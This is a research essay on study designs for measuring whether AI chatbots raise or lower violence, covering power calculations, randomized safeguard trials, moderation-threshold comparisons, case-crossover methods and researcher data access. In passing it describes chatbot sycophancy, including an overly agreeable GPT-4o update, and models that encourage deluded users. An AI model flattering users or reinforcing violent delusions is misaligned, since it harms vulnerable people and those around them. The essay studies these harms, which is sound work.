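Access to a chatbot also gives users practical help and takes up their time, so researchers can learn little about persuasion from an estimate of its total effect. They can avoid this problem by giving each group a different version of the model, but only if the versions differ solely in how they argue.

Suppose a company makes its model less ready to agree with users. The old version's flattery caused three assaults a year per million users, but it also kept people talking longer, and the extra hours at home prevented two. Removing the flattery also removes those extra hours, so assaults fall by only one. A researcher who attributed the whole change to content would conclude that flattery had caused one assault per million users when it had caused three.

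Chatbots can also affect violence in a way that radio could not, because the company can read what the user writes. If it warns the police in time, access to the chatbot may prevent an attack without changing what the user believes or wants. If a company changes its rules for contacting the police, as OpenAI has done, a study comparing violence before and after the change could find a fall even if the model's replies stayed the same.

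#### A stable treatment

*The Birth of a Nation* toured for almost five years as essentially the same film, but a chatbot can change several times in one year while keeping its name. A study covering that year would average the effects of all the versions. If one version raised violence among users by 12% during the month it was in use and the others had no effect, the average increase for the year would be 1%. Researchers might dismiss that as negligible and miss the dangerous version.

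RTLM's content changed too, so this is not entirely new. But its broadcasts could matter only while the station was on the air, and economists studied them years later. Chatbot researchers usually want to know what current models do, and the evidence goes out of date quickly. For example, when the results of the Reddit experiment on hostile users came out, people were already using much stronger models than the ones it had tested. The estimate is still valid for the older models, but applying it to later ones requires a separate argument about how they differ.

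### Average effects and rare harm

Researchers can still estimate the average effect of access to a chatbot when every user gets different content. If access is random, the difference in violence between people with and without it measures that effect, however much their conversations varied. Doctors accept the same reasoning in drug trials, where patients react differently to the same pill. The average also includes attacks that the chatbot prevented, which a collection of alarming transcripts would miss, so a government can use it to judge whether permitting the product raises or lowers violence.

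Chatbots could also help prevent violence, so it is unreasonable to assume that all their effects run in the same direction. Stockwell describes DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories. In a test with 2,000 believers, conversations with it reduced their confidence in the theories by 20%, and some of the reductions lasted up to two months. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 online safety specialists, who expected AI to help extremists produce propaganda but also to help others answer it. Neither source measured violence.

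The objection to relying on the average is that it can hide serious harm to a small group. In an invented example, 10 million people use a chatbot, and 10,000 of them are especially vulnerable, perhaps because they have violent delusions:

| | Vulnerable users | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Violent acts a year without the chatbot | 100 | 9,990 | 10,090 |
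| Violent acts a year with the chatbot | 150 | 9,940 | 10,090 |

Suppose a chatbot's users would commit about 10,000 violent acts without it, including 100 by vulnerable users. If the chatbot raises violence among vulnerable users by half and lowers it among everyone else by 0.5%, the average effect is about zero. Even without the decrease among other users, the 50 additional acts would be hard to detect in the total, because chance typically moves a count of 10,000 up or down by about 100. Among vulnerable users alone, chance would typically move the count by only about 10, so an increase of 50 would stand out.

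Researchers can find such an effect only if they know how to divide the users, as Adena's team divided German towns by their history of antisemitism. For chatbots, the relevant division might be by psychosis, isolation or an existing plan to attack, none of which appears in ordinary crime statistics. Testing dozens of divisions until one gives a striking result would produce false positives.

People who want an average effect and people who worry about rare harm are partly answering different questions. In the invented example, banning the chatbot would leave the total number of violent acts unchanged, but there would be 50 fewer if its developer could stop it from encouraging deluded users and keep everything else the same. An average effect of zero is therefore a reason not to expect a ban to reduce violence, but it is not a reason to leave the chatbot as it is.

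Knowing the vulnerable group would not settle everything, because harm and prevention can also cancel out within it. Let p1 be the share of people who commit a violent act with access to the chatbot and p0 the share who do so without it. The share who commit one because of the access must lie between these limits:

max(0, p1 − p0) and min(p1, 1 − p0)

If 1% of people commit violence with access to the chatbot and 1% do without it, the share of people whose violence it caused could be anywhere from 0 to 1%. At the lower limit, the chatbot had no effect on anyone. At the upper limit, it caused every violent act among people with access and prevented an equal number by others. The upper limit is very unlikely, but comparing rates of violence with and without access can't rule it out, however large the study.

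A chatbot can push the same person both toward violence and away from it, as Chail's AI companion may have done. A study that recorded only whether he killed anyone would count him as a case in which nothing happened.

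## Study designs that could detect an effect on violence

A study's ability to detect an effect on violence depends first on how many violent acts it counts. Researchers usually want 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false positive. To meet both standards, the true effect must be at least about 2.8 times the estimate's standard error (1.96 for the 5% test plus 0.84 for 80% power).

### How long an outage would have to last

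Suppose researchers know how many incidents, E, to expect during an outage. If the incidents are independent of one another (a Poisson count), chance typically moves the total up or down by √E. An outage that prevents a share d of the incidents removes d·E of them, so the researchers need:

d·E = 2.8·√E, or E = 7.84 / d²

Müller and Schwarz linked outages in Germany to a 12% lower probability of a hate crime. To detect a 12% fall in the number of incidents, a study needs 544 expected incidents. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) counts 10,881 hate crime incidents in the United States that year, or 29.8 a day, so the outages would have to total about 18 days. The ChatGPT outages in the share-trading study totaled 35 hours. Detecting a 1% fall would require 78,400 expected incidents, or 7.2 years of outages.

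These figures are optimistic, because nobody knows the expected number exactly. If researchers estimate it from a comparison period as long as the outage, they need twice as many incidents. Hate crimes also come in bursts after alarming news, which makes the count vary more than assumed in the formula. Finally, the previous year's count would be a poor baseline for detecting a 1% change, because hate crime incidents fell by 7.0% from 2024 to 2025 among police agencies that reported in both years.

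Recent counts are incomplete as well. According to JNS's *Hate crimes down 7% nationwide* (2026), the FBI's 2026 data covered about 90% of the country for January to March but only 21% for August. A study of the September 2026 disruption to three chatbots would have to wait for the remaining data. Asian Americans Advancing Justice's *FBI Hate Crime Data Reveals Persistent Threats to Asian Americans* argues that victims who lose trust in the authorities are less likely to come forward. If so, the count can fall even when violence does not.

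### Randomly assigning stricter safeguards

A chatbot company doesn't have to wait for an accident. It could keep its current safeguards for one random group of users and give another group stricter ones, such as the crisis mode that American prosecutors requested in December 2026. The difference in violence between the groups would be the effect of the stricter safeguards on users of that product, by whatever route. Because chance affects the counts in both groups, the number of users needed in each is:

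n = 15.7 / (r·d²)

r is the share of users who commit a violent act in a year, and d is the proportional change that the trial should be able to detect.

| Outcome | Yearly rate (r) | Users per group, 5% change | Users per group, 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide, world rate | 5 per 100,000 | 125 million | 7.8 million |
| Murder, United States, 2025 | 4.1 per 100,000 | 153 million | 9.6 million |
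| A violent act by one user in 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 6.3 million | 390,000 |
| Arrest for violent crime, United States, 2025 | 1.2 per 1,000 | 5.2 million | 320,000 |
| Violent crime among Swedish psychiatric patients | 26 per 1,000 | 240,000 | 15,000 |

The American rates come from the FBI's report. The Swedish rate comes from *Associations between individual antipsychotics and the risk of arrests and convictions*, which followed 74,925 people prescribed antipsychotic drugs. In periods without the drugs, their rate of violent crime ranged from 26 to 77 per 1,000 people a year. A trial in such a group could be far smaller, but it would need at least three times as many people as the last row of the table shows, because offences by the same man are not independent. The 8,815 men arrested for violence in that study accounted for 25,559 violent crimes, about three each.

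Two groups of 6.3 million would be little more than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI therefore has enough users for a trial, but it doesn't know which of them commit violence.

A trial that includes all users would be inefficient because most of them would never trigger the stricter safeguards. Suppose one user in 1,000 ever triggers them, 1% of those users commit a violent act within a year, and the safeguards halve that rate. If one in 1,000 of all users commits a violent act within a year, the safeguards reduce total violence by only 0.5%, and the trial needs 628 million people per group. If the company instead randomly assigns users only when they trigger the safeguards, it needs about 6,300 per group. It would have to run the same detection software on both groups and follow everyone from assignment, including people who later stop using the service.

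Users can also escape a stricter version by opening a second account, as Van Rootselaar did after her ban, or by moving to a competitor. The trial would then measure the effect of one company acting alone, but it would understate the effect of every company adopting the same rule. If these escapes halve the measured effect, the trial needs four times as many users to keep the same statistical power.

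If the stricter version sends more cases to the police, arrests may rise in that group even if violence falls. Researchers would need an outcome that depends less on police attention, such as injuries treated in hospital.

### Staggered releases, age limits and moderation thresholds

A company could also release a new model in some regions a few months before others, preferably choosing the regions at random. Comparing the regions would show the effect of early access to that model. This design would resemble the studies of American television, except that people can use a VPN to get a chatbot that their region doesn't have yet.

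Staggering a release matters most when crime is already changing quickly. The FBI estimates that murders in the United States fell by 18.1% in 2025, and its preliminary figures show a further fall of 23.0% in the first half of 2026. A model released to the whole country during that period could appear to reduce murders regardless of its actual effect. But a short delay leaves researchers with few murders to compare, so they can detect only large effects. The country had about 14,000 murders in 2025. At that rate, if half the population got a model three months before the other half, each half would have about 1,750 murders during the delay, and researchers could detect only a change of about 9% or more.

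If a government sets a minimum age of 18 for chatbots, researchers can use a regression discontinuity design, which would compare violence among people just under 18 and people who have just turned 18. The two groups are much alike, so a sudden change in violence at that birthday could be an effect of access. The comparison could easily mislead, because an 18th birthday may also bring legal alcohol, adult courts and the end of school. A better test is whether the jump at 18 changes once the age limit takes effect. Teenagers who lie about their age would shrink the estimate. The result would also apply only to people around 18, and under-18s made up just 10% of violent-crime arrests at the American agencies that reported for all of 2024 and 2025.

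The same design works for moderation. Suppose software scores accounts for signs of violent intent from 0 to 100, and the company suspends those that score 90 or more. Accounts that score 89 and 90 should be almost alike apart from the suspension, so a difference in later violence between their owners would be the effect of the suspension. Only the company has the scores, though it could share them with outside researchers. With 100,000 accounts just below the cutoff and 100,000 just above it, the study could detect a change as small as about 9% in the rate of violence if 2% of the owners committed a violent act in a year. If only 0.1% did, the change would have to be at least 40% for the study to detect it.

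Human judgement, such as the discussion of Van Rootselaar's messages at OpenAI, can bias this comparison. If reviewers suspend only the people who worry them most, those just above and below the line no longer differ only by chance. Researchers can instead compare everyone above the line with everyone below it, whatever the reviewers decided, and use the line as an instrumental variable for suspension. If the company also calls the police at the same score, the study can't separate the effect of suspension from the effect of the call. The study also doesn't show how suspension affects people with a score of 99, who may be the most dangerous.

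### Changes of model version

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and withdrew it within days. The content of ChatGPT's responses changed while access to it stayed the same, so anyone with dated crime records could compare those days with the days around them. But the episode was very short. The United States has about 38 murders a day at the 2025 rate, so over four days researchers could detect only a change of about 23% or more in all murders, including those by people who had never used ChatGPT. If users of the model committed a tenth of the murders, the rate among them would have had to more than triple for researchers to detect it.

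When a company permanently retires a model, researchers can compare much longer periods than they can with the April update, which changed one model for a few days. But a replacement usually differs from the old model in many ways, including its knowledge, speed and willingness to help with dangerous requests, so any change in violence would be the combined effect of these differences. If the company withdraws the old model from free users first, paying users can serve as a comparison group, provided the parallel-trends assumption holds.

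Researchers also need a first stage, a measure of how differently the versions behaved. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that in the chat window, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and pushed back more, although it still showed nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Behaviour can also change under the same version name. When the study tested ChatGPT-5 through the API, the connection that software developers use, harmful behaviours outnumbered protective ones by about ten to one in August 2025, but protective ones were ahead by a similar margin in October.

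Tests through the API may not show what ordinary users received. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the API with the normal user interface. On a measure of moral sycophancy (siding with the user in moral conflicts), ChatGPT-5.3 scored 20% through the API and 44% to 45% in the interface. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 22% through the API and 38% in a run through the interface. A researcher who relied on the API would have underestimated the sycophancy of both products. Companies could prevent this error by saving samples of real replies from each version while it is in use.

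Some users notice a new version and react to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users compared replies from different ChatGPT releases, and that some complained of constant agreement. If annoyed users leave and flattered ones stay, the people using ChatGPT after a change will differ from those who used it before. Researchers should therefore follow everyone who used the old version, including those who left.

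### The same person at another time

A case-crossover study compares offenders' chatbot use just before the act with their own earlier use. It needs far fewer people because it includes only those who committed violence. According to *The case-crossover design via penalized regression*, the method is best suited to acute events. *An Association between Initiation of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Suicide*, a Swedish study of antidepressants, describes it as suited to effects that follow their cause within hours or days rather than years.

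Researchers have already used this kind of comparison to study violence. *Triggers for Violent Criminality in Patients With Psychotic Disorders* (2016) used Swedish registers covering 2.8 million people to compare the week after a stressful event with earlier weeks in the same person's life. After a parent's death, the odds of committing a violent crime were 5.0 times as high among patients with schizophrenia and related disorders, and 1.7 times as high among people with no psychiatric diagnosis. Unlike most bereavements, a conversation with a chatbot may be part of a person's plan to commit violence.

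Suppose police obtain the chat records of 1,000 violent offenders and check whether each used a chatbot on the day before the offence and on the same weekday four weeks earlier. Of these, 800 used one on both days or on neither, 120 only on the day before the offence, and 80 only on the earlier day. The estimated odds ratio is 120/80, or 1.5. Only the 200 people whose use differed between the two days contribute to the estimate, and about 194 are enough for 80% power if the true ratio is 1.5. Detecting a ratio of 1.05 would take about 13,000 such people, which means a total sample of about 66,000 offenders.

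People who talk to a chatbot every day would drop out of this calculation. *Prescription medicine use by pedestrians*, a French study of road accidents, likewise counts only people whose exposure changed. For heavy users, researchers would need a finer measure, such as hours of use or whether the person discussed a grievance. The gap between the two periods also matters. The pedestrian study repeated its analysis with 90 gaps, from 30 to 119 days. If a delusion has been growing in conversation for six months, the person was already exposed four weeks before the attack, and a study that uses a day from that week as its comparison will miss most of the effect.

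Rising chatbot use biases the estimate in the other direction, because people are more likely to have used a chatbot on the later of any two days. *Medication safety research by observational study design* describes a correction, the case-time-control design, which measures the trend among people who did not have the event being studied. If 110 comparable non-offenders used a chatbot only on the later day and 90 only on the earlier one, the trend gives a ratio of 1.22. Dividing the offenders' ratio of 1.5 by 1.22 gives an adjusted ratio of 1.23.

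Pollution studies control for trends by choosing comparison days both before and after the event. *Association between fine particulate matter (PM2.5) and violence cases in South Korea* used the same weekdays within the same month. Using later days works because an assault doesn't affect pollution levels. This design would fail for chatbot use, because an offender who is in custody after the assault can't use a chatbot on the later comparison days.

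None of these corrections deals with changes in the offender's intent. Researchers could reduce that problem by studying changes to the chatbot that the offender didn't choose, such as a new version reaching their account that week. They would also need records for every offender in a category. If police search for chat logs only when they already suspect that a chatbot played a part, the sample will exaggerate its role.

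### Threats and police calls as substitutes

In any study design, an effect is easier to detect when the outcome is more common. In 2025, American agencies that file detailed incident reports recorded 15,522 homicide offences and 3.8 million assault offences, a category that includes simple assault and intimidation. Because assaults are about 245 times as common, a trial that counts assaults instead of homicides needs about 1/245 as many users to detect the same proportional change.

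Stricter safeguards may not reduce assaults by the same proportion as homicides, however. The number of users needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, and the square root of 245 is about 16. Counting assaults therefore makes the trial weaker if the safeguards reduce assaults by less than about a sixteenth as much, such as less than about 0.3% when they reduce homicides by 5%. This could happen if the safeguards mainly interrupt long planning, since many assaults are unplanned quarrels.

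Threats that users type into the chatbot are even more common, and a company can count them without police records. But they are a poor substitute for measuring violence when the safeguard changes what people are willing to type. Users who learn that the system reports threats may stop making them or write them elsewhere, which lowers the count without reducing the danger. A chatbot that encourages people to talk about their anger could increase threats while reducing attacks. Surveys of attitudes are no more reliable, since chatbots' effects on opinions and actions were almost uncorrelated in the petition experiments.

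Police calls have the advantage of recording events outside the chat, but they are misleading if the chatbot changes who calls, for example by advising frightened partners to phone the police.

Researchers who use a substitute measure for violence have to show that interventions that change the substitute also change violence, and by roughly how much. A correlation between threats and attacks is not enough, because the same people may be prone to both. In a trial, researchers could count threats for all users and check them against violence in one country where they can get data on both.

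### Linking chatbot use to police records

Danish labour research is a model for linking AI use to official records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses surveys on chatbots that Statistics Denmark ran in 2023 and 2024. Each time, the agency invited 115,000 workers through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and about 25,000 gave complete answers. The workers came from 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and software developers. Because the agency had selected them by de-identified personal number, Humlum and Vestergaard could match every answer to monthly records of earnings and hours.

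Researchers used difference-in-differences around ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and ruled out average effects larger than 2% on users' earnings and hours. They repeated the analysis using only differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies, which workers are less likely to have chosen for themselves.

A survey of that size can't do the same for violence. Everyone in the sample has earnings, but at the American arrest rate, 25,000 people would produce only about 30 arrests for violence a year. If half of them used chatbots, the study couldn't detect an increase in arrests much smaller than a doubling. Police probably arrest accountants and teachers less often than the average American. People planning violence may also ignore the survey or lie in it, and nearly four in five of the invited workers didn't give complete answers.

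Unlike a survey, companies' records could cover enough people, and the Nordic countries already have the data on violence. *Risk of Subjection to Violence and Perpetration of Violence* describes how Sweden's ten-digit personal number connects hospital records with criminal convictions going back to 1973. Chatbot accounts carry an email address or a phone number, which someone would have to match to a personal number. Population size is also a problem. Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland have about 28 million people in total, and a trial with 6.3 million in each group would need almost half of them. Following people for five years would cut the number to about 1.3 million per group, but the company would probably replace the model several times in that period.

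Crime records identify only the offenders police find. American police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes in 2025, so a study that matches users to offenders would miss more than half of the offences. If a chatbot's advice helped some offenders avoid arrest, the study would understate the harm.

Psychiatric services could recruit a smaller group at higher risk. Danish researchers searched patients' notes for mentions of chatbots and found 181 notes on 126 patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. They judged that 38 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the number of such notes has risen over time, but staff may just ask about chatbots more often now. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposes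 starting with case reports that patients have agreed to. Those would help researchers decide what to measure, and a trial could then follow consenting patients through the crime register.

### Privacy and ethics

Conversations with a chatbot can reveal a user's illnesses, sexuality and unreported crimes, so linking them to police files is a serious intrusion. The designs differ in how much of this data they need. A randomized trial doesn't need any text. The company can send a statistics agency a list of accounts and their assigned groups, and the agency can match the list to convictions and give the researchers only the total for each group. A case-crossover study needs dates and times of use. Only a study of which replies preceded an attack needs the conversations themselves.

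In Sweden, ethics boards can let researchers use existing registers without asking each person for consent, as in the study of antidepressants and suicide. Whether they should allow the same for chat records is less clear, because people confide things to chatbots that no register contains. But requiring consent could bias the results, since the people most likely to commit violence may refuse, and those who agree may write more carefully.

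A company can ethically test stricter safeguards while it is uncertain whether they help, but it can't weaken safeguards to see whether more people get hurt. Stricter safeguards might not help, because a system that ends every conversation about violence might send users to a less careful competitor, or cut off the kind of reply that Chail said had made him give himself up. An independent committee should monitor the results and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. Before the trial starts, the researchers also need to decide what they will do if they discover a plan to attack someone.

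### Who can get the data

European law may give outside researchers access to unpublished company data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), making it the first chatbot to come under the law (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). The duties apply from January 2027. Under Article 40(4), approved researchers can request such data if their project helps to explain "systemic risks" in the European Union. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list public security and serious harm to physical and mental well-being among these risks. Researchers can also study whether a company's safeguards work, which would include comparing accounts around a moderation threshold.

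It is uncertain whether the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers ChatGPT conversations that don't involve a web search. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, based on the 159.1 million users of its search function. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat service that doesn't necessarily search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission hasn't decided whether it is one.

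Researchers applying for data must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator's guide for requests to companies based in Ireland, adds that the data must be necessary and proportionate to the purpose. Projects that pose a high risk to people's privacy also need a formal assessment of that risk. The regulator has 80 working days to decide but can take longer. The company can then ask for changes to the request, though commercial considerations alone don't justify an automatic refusal. Researchers may have to work inside a secure system from which they can't remove the data. In 2026 an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, described the process as at a very early stage.

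Even a successful request under Article 40 gives researchers only existing data. The article doesn't require OpenAI to assign safeguards at random, and it gives no access to police records, which researchers would have to obtain from each country.

The AI companies have separately given some outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

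If the agreed scope allowed it, such evaluators could check that a company had assigned users at random, record when each version changed, and confirm that the company had reported every outcome it measured. They would be most useful if they published the analysis plan before anyone saw the results, because a company that found more violence among users of its current product would have a reason to prefer a different analysis.
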